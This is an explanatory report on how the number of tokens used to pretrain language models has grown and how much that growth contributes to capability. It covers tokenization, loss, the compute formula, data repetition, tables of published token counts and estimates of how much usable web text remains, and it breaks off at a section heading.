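# Growth in Pretraining Token Counts and Its Contribution to Language Model Capability

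## Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on a large body of text, called a corpus, by repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to what actually comes next. This first stage of training, usually the largest, is called pretraining. A later stage, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding.

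Language models now train on far more text than they did in 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used about 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Alibaba's Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion, according to *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on curating multilingual training text. Models improved enormously over the same period, but they also became larger, ran on far more hardware and benefited from better methods, so their improvement over time doesn't show how much the extra text contributed. Separating out its effect requires a few definitions.

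### Tokens

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding: start from single characters (strictly, bytes), find the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, merge it into a new unit, and repeat until the vocabulary has some tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Common words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. The example in OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) is the sentence "tiktoken is great!", which becomes six tokens:

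t | ik | token | is | great | !

Each space belongs to the word that follows it. A newer OpenAI tokenizer also produces six tokens but splits the first word into t, ikt and oken.

Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, ran an English word list through one tokenizer, which encoded 6,015 words as one token, 37,012 as two and 26,283 as three. But the single-token words are the most common in the language, so ordinary prose has fewer tokens per word than the list suggests. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. The corpus that Kaplan and colleagues used fits this reasonably well, with 16.2 billion words in 22.9 billion tokens.

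The amount of text per token depends on the tokenizer and the language. A Japanese birthday greeting takes 14 tokens in the encoding OpenAI used for GPT-3 and 8 in the one for GPT-4o. A trillion tokens at one company is therefore not quite the same amount of text as a trillion at another, but the difference is small compared with a thousandfold growth in token counts.

### Loss

Researchers measure how well a model predicts by testing it on text kept out of training. For each token, they record the probability p that the model gave it based on the tokens before it. The loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats, and the model's loss is the average over all the tokens. A token's loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, 2.30 if the probability was 0.1, and zero if it was 1.

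*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, describes a family of small models trained from scratch on Polish texts from before 1918. The smallest, with 47 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.10 nats, and the largest, with 349 million, reached 2.67. These losses are equivalent to guessing among about 22 and 14 equally likely tokens, respectively, so a difference of a few tenths of a nat is meaningful.

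### Parameters and compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count, N, is its size. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that the training run uses. Kaplan and colleagues worked out a simple estimate of it. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4N. With D for the number of tokens processed in training, that gives

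C ≈ 6 × N × D

The estimate closely matches the compute Meta reports for the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.79 × 10²⁵, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so for them N is the number of active parameters. For Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, *ÜberWeb* uses only the 13 billion active ones in the formula.

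Training compute depends on the product of N and D, so runs with very different model sizes and token counts can use about the same compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 325 billion tokens, at 5.46 × 10²³ operations, and Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the tokens, at 5.63 × 10²³. The split that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute is called compute-optimal. One estimate in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla study, puts it at 20 tokens per parameter for a model with a billion parameters. Many developers now deliberately use far more tokens than that, a practice called overtraining, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at 4,500 tokens per parameter, is a fairly extreme case.

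The formula also shows why the historical record is hard to interpret. Doubling the tokens for a model of fixed size also doubles the compute, so comparing an old model with a new one nearly always mixes the effect of more tokens with the effect of more compute.

### Why more tokens lower the loss

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to split a model's loss into three parts. The first is a floor that remains because no reader could predict every next word. The second comes from the model having too few parameters to represent the patterns in language. The third comes from too little training text, and is the only part that more tokens can shrink.

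The reason it should shrink smoothly over many orders of magnitude is less obvious. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. A word far back in a text still carries some information about the next one, but the correlation weakens with distance n, roughly as n^(−β). A model can only exploit correlations that stand out from the chance patterns in its training text, which have a size of about 1/√P in a sample of P tokens. With a hundred times the text, this noise is ten times smaller, so the model can learn weaker correlations. Setting the strength of the correlation equal to the noise gives a usable context length that grows as P^(1/(2β)).

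Longer context makes the next token more predictable, and the remaining uncertainty falls towards its floor as n^(−γ). Combining the two, the excess loss should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)), where both exponents depend on the language and not on the model. When Cagnetta and colleagues measured the exponents on generated children's-style stories and on Wikipedia articles, the prediction closely matched the losses of models they trained on the same text. These corpora are small, and the theory assumes that models learn short-range patterns fast enough for context length to be the bottleneck. It is not known whether that still holds at trillions of tokens.

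In this argument, P is the sample size. Training on the same text again does not change the sample or its chance patterns.

### Loss and benchmark scores

People mostly want to know whether a model can answer questions or write working code, and they test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Loss loosely predicts benchmark scores.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh text, repeated text and paraphrases. When they plotted average benchmark results against loss, all the runs fell on a single curve, so models with the same loss had similar average results regardless of how they had reached that loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found a much less consistent relationship when they looked at 46 tasks individually.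 Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse.

Averaging probably explains much of this disagreement. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on single tasks varies considerably between successive snapshots of a training run, especially for small models, and cites earlier findings that averages over many tasks vary less. Averaging can't explain all of it, because *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) includes models with similar pretraining loss but different downstream results, including pairs in which the model with the lower loss did worse.

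A fair comparison of models trained on different corpora requires measuring their loss on the same held-out text, and Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text can change which corpus looks better. On one question-answering benchmark, the web corpus RedPajama looked better than C4 when they measured loss on C4 text, but worse when they measured it on program code. A lower loss is decent evidence that a model is better on average, but weak evidence about any single skill.

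### What "more data" can mean

A developer who trains on "more data" may simply have processed more tokens, or may have collected more distinct human-written text. These come apart as soon as training goes over the corpus more than once (each full pass is an epoch):

10 trillion unique tokens × 1 epoch = 10 trillion training tokens

2.5 trillion unique tokens × 4 epochs = 10 trillion training tokens

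The two runs take the same compute for a model of a given size, and a headline token count may not show which one took place. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) states the convention used with the compute formula, which counts a token twice if it appears in two epochs. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which draws on the research group Epoch AI, counts each example once, however often it is repeated in training. The second run above therefore has 10 trillion tokens by the first convention and 2.5 trillion by the second.

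Training on repeated data can still lower the loss. In the Polish project, a second pass over the whole corpus lowered it by 0.09 to 0.12 nats, while moving to the next larger model lowered it by 0.20 to 0.23. About half of the second-pass gain came in the last tenth of the run, when the training schedule winds down, and a one-pass run would presumably have gained from this too.

Qin and colleagues express the value of such tokens as a factor η between 0 and 1, so that D fresh tokens plus D′ derived ones are equivalent to D + ηD′ fresh ones. This sum is the effective data. For example, with a hypothetical η of 0.8, four passes over 2.5 trillion tokens would count as 2.5 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 8.5 trillion fresh tokens, and with a hypothetical η of 0.2, they would count as 4 trillion.

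"More data" can also mean better-chosen tokens, with no increase in the count. Meta's team removed duplicate pages and boilerplate from the Llama 3 corpus, used classifiers to select good documents, and settled on a mix with about a quarter mathematical and reasoning text and 17% code. This kind of selection reduces the amount of text available, because every filter discards some. Lovelace and colleagues argue that across the field, raw text is abundant but text good enough to survive filtering is in short supply.

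Finally, a model may have written some of the tokens. Qin and colleagues had a small model rewrite each document in their corpus up to 16 times, for instance as a table or a list of questions and answers. Such synthetic data adds distinct tokens to the corpus, but most of what it contains was already in the originals, so Qin and colleagues give it its own η, as they do for repeats.

### Compute-equivalent gain

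Comparing different kinds of improvement, such as a better corpus and a better training method, requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with an improvement, and C′ is the estimated training compute needed to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C. An improvement that lets a model match an ordinary one trained with five times the compute therefore has a gain of 5.

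This works for text as well as for methods. FineWeb is a large filtered web corpus, and FineWeb-Edu is a much more strictly filtered version of it. According to the curves fitted in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a model trained on FineWeb needs 1.5 to 1.6 times the compute to reach the same benchmark scores as one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Stricter filtering therefore gave a gain of about 1.5 on those benchmarks and at that scale.

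The compute-equivalent gain from an improvement depends on the benchmark and on the amount of training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that further training on the same carefully cleaned set of scientific text gave a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), because some improvements are worth more in large runs than in small ones. A gain measured in a small experiment may therefore not carry over to a large model.

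### The counterfactual

Suppose the supply of human-written training text had stopped growing at some date, while hardware, budgets and methods kept improving as they did. How much higher would the loss of today's models be, and how much extra compute would it take to make up the difference?

Llama 3's predecessor, Llama 2, was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. If Meta had only had those tokens for Llama 3 but had still spent 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, it could have run the 405-billion-parameter model over them almost nine times, or made a single pass with a model of about 3.5 trillion parameters. It could also have paraphrased the text, or filtered it harder and repeated the best of it. The effect of freezing the token supply is the gap between Llama 3 and the best of these alternatives. The gap between Llama 3 and Llama 2 is much larger because it also reflects a nearly fiftyfold increase in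 compute.

"Stopped growing" can mean either that people stopped writing or that developers stopped collecting text. In the first case, developers could keep enlarging their corpora until they had collected everything already written, though the text would not cover later events. Nobody will write any more pre-1918 Polish, for example, but libraries can go on scanning what they have. In the second case, people keep writing but the corpus stays fixed from that day. The Llama arithmetic uses this second, harsher assumption.

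## How fast training token counts have grown

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, was trained on a corpus of about 11 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2026, was trained on 33 trillion. That is 3,000 times as many, or roughly a tripling every year. But the rate depends a lot on which models are compared and what is counted, and estimates for language models in general range from 1.7× to 3.7× a year. Over five years, 1.7× a year compounds to a factor of 14 and 3.7× a year to almost 700, so the choice of estimate greatly affects how much less training text there would have been if the supply had been frozen.

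### The published counts

The table below lists well-known models and some recent ones. The dates and most of the figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI's database of notable models. The later figures come mainly from the developers' technical reports, including *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Kimi K2* (2025) from the Chinese company Moonshot, and *Motif 3* (2026) from Motif Technologies. *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) supplies the figures for Prelude 9B, a European model with public training data. For mixture-of-experts models, the last column divides by the active parameters.

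| Model | Date | Parameters, billions (active) | Training tokens, trillions | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 1.5 | 0.011 (corpus) | 7 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | 280 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | 70 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Llama 1 | Feb 2023 | 65 | 1.4 | 22 |
| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | 70 | 2.0 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | Apr 2024 | 70 | 15 | 210 |
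| Llama 3 405B | Jul 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 (37) | 14.8 | 400 |
| Qwen3 235B | Apr 2025 | 235 (22) | 36 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1,000 (32) | 15.5 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | 284 (13) | 32 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 1,600 (49) | 33 | 670 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2,800 (104) | not published | unknown |
| Motif 3 | Aug 2026 | 314 (13) | 12.5 | 950 |
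| Prelude 9B | Dec 2026 | 9 | 10 | 1,100 |

Sources differ by about a tenth on the token counts of a few older models. For example, Epoch AI's database lists 300 billion tokens for Gopher, while *Emergent Abilities* lists 325 billion. Meta's Llama 3 report lists 1.8 trillion for Llama 2.

Token counts rose in jumps. They stayed flat between GPT-3 and Gopher, while developers spent their extra compute on larger models. Chinchilla was then trained on more than four times as many tokens as Gopher, and Llama 3 on seven and a half times as many as Llama 2, which came out nine months earlier. The ratio of tokens to parameters rose even faster than token counts as overtraining became common.

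The GPT-2 row is not directly comparable with the others because OpenAI never published how many passes it made over the corpus. Epoch AI estimates GPT-2's training compute at 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. Dividing by 6N gives about 210 billion processed tokens, or 19 passes over the 11-billion-token corpus. If that compute estimate is right, processed tokens grew about 160-fold from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or 2.0× a year. The tripling at the start of this section instead compares GPT-2's corpus with DeepSeek's processed tokens. GPT-3 is a safer starting point. From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the count grew 110-fold in 5.9 years, or 2.2× a year.

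### Epoch AI's estimate of 3.7× a year

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets are growing 3.7× a year. Its database has about 200 language models with a known or estimated dataset size. The earliest is a small neural network from September 2010 trained on 6.4 million words, and the latest are from August 2025. Fitting an ordinary least-squares line to the base-10 logarithm of dataset size against publication date reproduces the estimate. The line rises by about 0.57 a year, which corresponds to annual growth of 10^0.57, or about 3.7×.

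A trend line fitted to all 200 models describes the typical notable model, whose training dataset has grown far more than the largest dataset has. In 2017, ten of the sixteen models in the database used two million words or fewer, because many researchers were competing for the best score on small standard corpora. By 2024, the smallest dataset in the database had 1.5 trillion tokens.

| Year | Median dataset | Largest dataset |
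|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 million | 130 billion |
| 2020 | about 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2024 | 7.6 trillion | 18 trillion |

The maximum token count roughly doubled every year from 2017 to 2024, while the median grew 17× a year until 2020 and about 5× a year after that. A rate of 3.7× a year is therefore a reasonable summary of the whole field, but much of that growth comes from small-data research dropping out of the sample. For the leading models, about 2× a year is more accurate.

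An older estimate, from 2022, put the growth of language datasets at only about 0.22 orders of magnitude (1.7×) a year. Its sample of 79 models went back to 1990, and growth was slow for much of that time. Notable models trained on fewer than a million words were still appearing in the early 2010s. The data suggested faster growth after 2014, but the sample was too small to be sure. The sample also ended before any model had trained on 10 trillion tokens.

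The starting date probably explains more of the discrepancy than the newer models do. Fitting the same kind of line to Epoch AI's current database, but only through the end of 2022, gives about 0.45 orders of magnitude a year. Moving the start from 1990 to 2010 therefore roughly doubles the estimate, and adding 2023 to 2025 raises it by another quarter. This split is approximate because the two samples also contain different models.

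Individual rows in the database need careful reading because the unit is the "datapoint", which can be a word, a token or, for some models that also handle images, a picture with its caption. GPT-3 is listed with 370 billion datapoints, although it processed 300 billion tokens. The listed figure is probably the number of words in its full corpus, since the corpus had 499 billion tokens, or about 370 billion words, and training used only part of it.

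The strangest entry is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 150 trillion tokens, four times as many as any count that a developer has published. OpenAI gave no exact count for this model. It has 5.1 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI lists its compute as 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so D = C/6N gives 160 trillion tokens. Epoch AI probably calculated its count from estimated compute in a similar way. If so, any error in the compute estimate also affects the token count, and it would be unwise to treat this model as the record holder. The entry hardly affects the 3.7× growth figure because it is only one of 200.

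### Slower growth since 2024

The published counts have grown more slowly since Llama 3. How much more slowly depends on the endpoints:

| Comparison | Period | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Llama 3 70B | May 2020 to Apr 2024 | 50× | 2.7× |
| Llama 3 70B to Qwen3 | Apr 2024 to Apr 2025 | 2.4× | 2.4× |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Dec 2024 to Apr 2026 | 2.2× | 1.8× |
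| Llama 3 70B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2024 to Apr 2026 | 2.2× | 1.5× |
| Qwen3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2025 to Apr 2026 | 0.9× | 0.9× |

The two DeepSeek models are useful to compare because the same company made both, with nearly the same tokenizer. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained on fewer tokens than the largest datasets of its time contained, so some of the increase in its successor was catching up. Alibaba's training datasets grew more, from 3 trillion tokens in November 2023 to 7 trillion, 18 trillion and finally 36 trillion in April 2025, a twelvefold increase in 17 months.

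No later model in the first table has passed Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. If the leading count had kept growing at 2.7× a year after Llama 3, it would have reached about 110 trillion by April 2026, or 205 trillion at Epoch AI's rate of 3.7×. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is well short of both. Several 2026 models, including Motif 3 and Prelude 9B, trained on less text than Llama 3 did two years earlier. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another, which trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. These developers have smaller budgets than Meta, so their counts are weak evidence about the frontier, but they show that an open model can be competitive in 2026 without a record-breaking corpus.

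This slowdown may not be a lasting one. Token counts in the table also stopped growing for the 19 months between GPT-3 and Gopher, then rose with Chinchilla three months later. The current plateau has lasted 20 months. Also, the developers with the largest budgets don't publish their counts, so 36 trillion is the record only among those that do.

A shortage of good text is one possible cause of the plateau. *Kimi K2* cites the limited supply of high-quality human data as a reason to improve token efficiency, or how much a model learns from each token. Raw text has not run out. Epoch AI estimates that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering. Limited hardware is another possible cause, since most of the recent counts come from Chinese developers, who have less access to advanced chips. The token counts alone aren't enough to determine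 which explanation is right.

### Token growth and compute growth

Estimates usually show the compute used to train frontier models growing 4 to 5× a year. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so the growth rates of parameters and tokens multiply to give the growth rate of compute. If tokens grew 2.2× a year, parameters must have grown about 1.8 to 2.3× a year, and tokens account for about half of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. If tokens grew 3.7× a year, parameters must have grown only 1.1 to 1.4× a year.

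This combines two different groups of models, however. The frontier compute estimates include closed models, while the 2.2× comes from two models with published token counts. For those two, the calculation looks quite different:

GPT-3: 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (0.3 × 10¹²) = 3.2 × 10²³ operations

DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) = 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tokens rose 110-fold but compute rose only about 31-fold, or 1.8× a year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nine times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but activates only 49 billion per token, less than a third of the number GPT-3 activates. All the extra compute therefore came from processing more tokens. From DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, compute tripled, and token growth accounts for about three-quarters of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

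The models trained on the most tokens did not necessarily use the most compute. Llama 3 405B used four times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on less than half the tokens. Among training runs in Epoch AI's database with a listed dataset size, the largest by compute is a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations and 30 trillion tokens. If the supply of text had been frozen, a developer that had put its compute into a larger model would have had less to replace than one that had put nearly all of it into more tokens.

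### What a published count leaves out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish token counts for their leading models, and Epoch AI's figure of 4.9 trillion for GPT-4 is an estimate. Open-weight developers, who let anyone download the trained model, used to disclose more, but this is changing. Moonshot published a count for Kimi K2 but not for its successor, Kimi K3. According to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), changes to the architecture and "refined training and data recipes" made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in K2. At launch, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* listed the training datasets and methods as undisclosed. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese news article about the training run, reports that Moonshot gave neither the total token count nor the GPU hours.

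K3's training token count is unknown and could fall almost anywhere within a wide range. If Moonshot kept K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters, K3 trained on about 50 trillion tokens, which would be a record. If it made a single pass over a corpus the size of K2's, the count would match K2's 15.5 trillion. Whether token counts have stopped growing since April 2025 depends partly on which estimate is closer.

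Differences between tokenizers are a smaller problem. Motif Technologies built a tokenizer that can merge several words, such as "of the", into a single token. It averages 5.68 bytes per token on English Wikipedia text, compared with 4.73 for DeepSeek-V4's tokenizer and 4.51 for Qwen3.5's. Based on results for English, Korean and mathematics, the company estimates that its 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the four other tokenizers it tested. On Chinese text, Motif 3's tokenizer averages fewer bytes per token than DeepSeek-V4's, at 3.51 compared with 4.20. A difference of 20 to 25% equals about three months of growth at 2.2× a year. That hardly affects a comparison with GPT-3, but it is enough to change the ranking of models released in the same year.

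Repetition is harder to correct for because developers rarely report it. DeepSeek is typical in giving no number of epochs for V4. It describes the corpus as "more than 32T tokens" of web pages, code, mathematics, long documents and other material, but gives no share for any category. DeepSeek built the corpus on top of V3's, with a larger multilingual part and more long documents, particularly scientific papers and technical reports. It also filtered out batches of automatically generated and templated web pages, to reduce the risk that training on machine-made text would degrade the model.

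DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion, apparently about one pass over the corpus for each. The corpus may contain fewer than 32 trillion distinct tokens, because developers often include their best sources several times and a stated total may count every copy. If DeepSeek kept all of V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, it added at most about 18 trillion new ones in the 16 months between the models, and fewer if the total includes copies.

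*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses its token counts in a much more useful way, because readers can separate distinct text from repeats. For every source, it lists the raw tokens, the number of epochs and the "effective" tokens, which are raw tokens multiplied by epochs, with no discount for repetition. Sources that the developers considered but left out have zero epochs. The raw counts are approximate, because they come from the descriptions published with each dataset and may use different tokenizers.

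The total is also a poor guide to how much of the text people wrote. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists its training data by file size, about 21.6 terabytes in all. Only a quarter of that is web and question-answering text. The largest category, at almost two-fifths, covers reasoning, planning, games and rewritten text, and most of the rest is worked reasoning about mathematics and code. File sizes don't convert exactly into tokens, but ordinary web pages are clearly a minority of the data. For A.X K2, SK Telecom generated new synthetic data with stronger open models and its own models, and substantially increased the share of programming data and records of models using tools. Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens also include passages that a model had rephrased. Some totals may include image tokens too, since Moonshot mixed images into the training data for *Kimi K2.5* (2026) from early in pretraining.

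Different developers' corpora also overlap heavily. About 70% of Motif 3's corpus comes from Nemotron, a collection of pretraining datasets that the chipmaker NVIDIA released for anyone to use. Motif Technologies therefore didn't have to collect most of its 12.5-trillion-token corpus itself. When a developer's token count rises this way, its new model trains on more text than the previous one did, but the total amount of text available for training may not have grown.

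## How much human text exists and how much has been used

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the web indexed by search engines holds about 510 trillion tokens of text. That is 14 times the largest training count any developer has disclosed. Much of this text is junk or duplication, and after adjusting for quality and repeated training, the paper estimates that about 300 trillion tokens are usable. Most of the text is years old. Developers have increased their token counts mainly by gathering more of it, since people write new public text far too slowly to explain the growth.

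### From web pages to usable tokens

Nobody publishes a count of all the pages on the web, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index. They picked 100 words ranging from common to rare, measured the share of documents in a large web corpus that contain each word, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if one document in a thousand contains a word and Google reports 250 million results, the index has about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimates also depend on the search tool, because Google's programming interface, which they used, reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page.

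The next step is the amount of text per page. Pages in Common Crawl average about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is a little higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from a simulation that draws each quantity from a range. The 95% interval is wide, from 130 to 2,100 trillion, mostly because the number of pages is uncertain.

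| Stock of raw text | Median, trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

Villalobos and colleagues then make two adjustments to the indexed web. For quality, they assume that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models much worse. The low end matches an experiment in which the best model trained on only a tenth of the raw crawl. For repetition, they multiply by 3 to 5. Earlier experiments had put the most that repeated passes could add at somewhere between 3× and 15×, but reaching 15× would take a very wasteful number of passes, so they capped the factor at 5. With rough midpoints for both adjustments, the result is

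510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion effective tokens

In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues give a central estimate of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Most of this is repetition, and dividing by 3 to 5 to remove it leaves 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens.

Even that may be too high. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a web corpus that NVIDIA released six months later, allows a rough check. Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens, with about 45% of its pages in English, so their quality range implies 6 to 23 trillion usable English tokens. *Nemotron-CC* reports 4.4 trillion distinct English tokens from 99 crawls. If the rest of the indexed web has the same yield, the usable stock is about 38 trillion distinct tokens, or 115 to 190 trillion effective ones, which is inside the published interval but near the bottom. NVIDIA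 could have filtered less strictly, so 4.4 trillion isn't a hard limit. But the 130 trillion figure counts each web address once, and many addresses carry nearly the same text, which may explain much of the difference.

### When the text was supposed to run out

To turn the stock into a date, Villalobos and colleagues needed a forecast of demand. They started from the largest datasets of 2024, which they put at about 10 trillion tokens, and extended the historical growth rate of 2.4× a year. They gave equal weight to a second forecast based on training compute. If a developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C = 6ND becomes

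D = √(20C / 6)

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would then need about 400 trillion tokens. They expected a run of that size in 2028, which is also their median date for using up the stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Overtraining brings the date forward. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, a run with the same compute needs about 2.2 (√5) times as many tokens, and the stock lasts until 2027. With a hundred times the usual number, it would have lasted only until 2025.

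Text runs out, in this sense, when a single training run uses the whole effective stock. Developers could still train larger models on the same text after that.

Villalobos and colleagues were much more pessimistic in the 2022 version of the paper, where they expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, and probably by 2024. They have since explained that they assumed high-quality text was about half web pages and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of only 10 trillion tokens. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text could be better training data than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text several times raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

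Meta's Llama 3 passed 10 trillion training tokens in April 2024, about when an earlier forecast predicted the supply would run out. Training continued because developers could by then use much more of the web. The estimated stock had grown roughly thirtyfold in two years, although people had not written nearly thirty times as much text. This is a good reason to be careful with any exhaustion date, which depends at least as much on how much text developers can use as on how much exists.

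Disclosed token use in 2026 is below the 2024 forecast. Growth of 2.4× a year from 10 trillion tokens would give about 58 trillion by 2026, but the highest published count is still Qwen3's 36 trillion, or 12% of the effective stock of 300 trillion. Starting from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion in April 2026, use would reach 300 trillion in early 2029 if it grew 2.2× a year, or in late 2031 if it grew 1.5× a year, the rate since Llama 3.

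The limit may be closer than those dates suggest. Thirty-three trillion tokens is a third to a half of the 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens in the estimate, and close to all of the 38 trillion implied by *Nemotron-CC*. The comparison is loose because not all of those 33 trillion tokens are human-written web text. Still, a developer that wants mostly fresh, well-filtered human text can probably double its token count only once or twice more, or three times if it is willing to repeat text.

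### Gathering old text

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted the text of everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023. The result, DCLM-Pool, has 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens, about seven times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on. All of it was online before chatbots were in wide use. Even if people had stopped publishing on the web at the end of 2022, developers could still have raised their raw token counts to well beyond today's level.

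Most of the pool's 200 billion documents must be repeat captures of pages already in it, because Villalobos and colleagues count only 75 billion distinct addresses in all of Common Crawl. This repetition also explains most of the gap between their 130 trillion tokens and the pool's 240 trillion. After filtering and removing duplicates, Li and colleagues kept 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.

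Public corpora grew as developers processed more of this archive. C4, an early corpus, has about 160 billion tokens, which is roughly what one crawl yields. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes cleaning a single crawl to get about 200 billion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes running a similar process over 96 crawls to get 15 trillion tokens, about 90 times as many as C4. The increase came largely from processing older crawls, dating back to 2013.

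Some of the increase is also double counting. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, and according to *Krutrim LLM* (2024), a paper on a model for Indian languages, about 2 billion of the 3 billion pages in a typical crawl had already appeared in earlier ones. *Nemotron-CC* estimates how much distinct text several well-known corpora contain once near-copies are gone:

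| Corpus | Total, trillions of tokens | Distinct human-written, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu-2 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 | 4.4 |

Of the tokens in Nemotron-CC, 1.9 trillion are synthetic. A developer that made one pass over DCLM-Baseline would report 3.8 trillion training tokens and one epoch, but because the dataset repeats text, the model would have seen the average passage almost four times.

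AI companies also get old text by buying rare and antique books, scanning them and destroying the copies, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models*. Single orders run from 1,000 to 1 million copies, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese news article. A million different books of 100,000 tokens each would be 100 billion tokens, only 0.3% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's token count. Companies presumably want the books for their quality, since the same number of tokens would cost much less from the web.

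### How fast new text arrives

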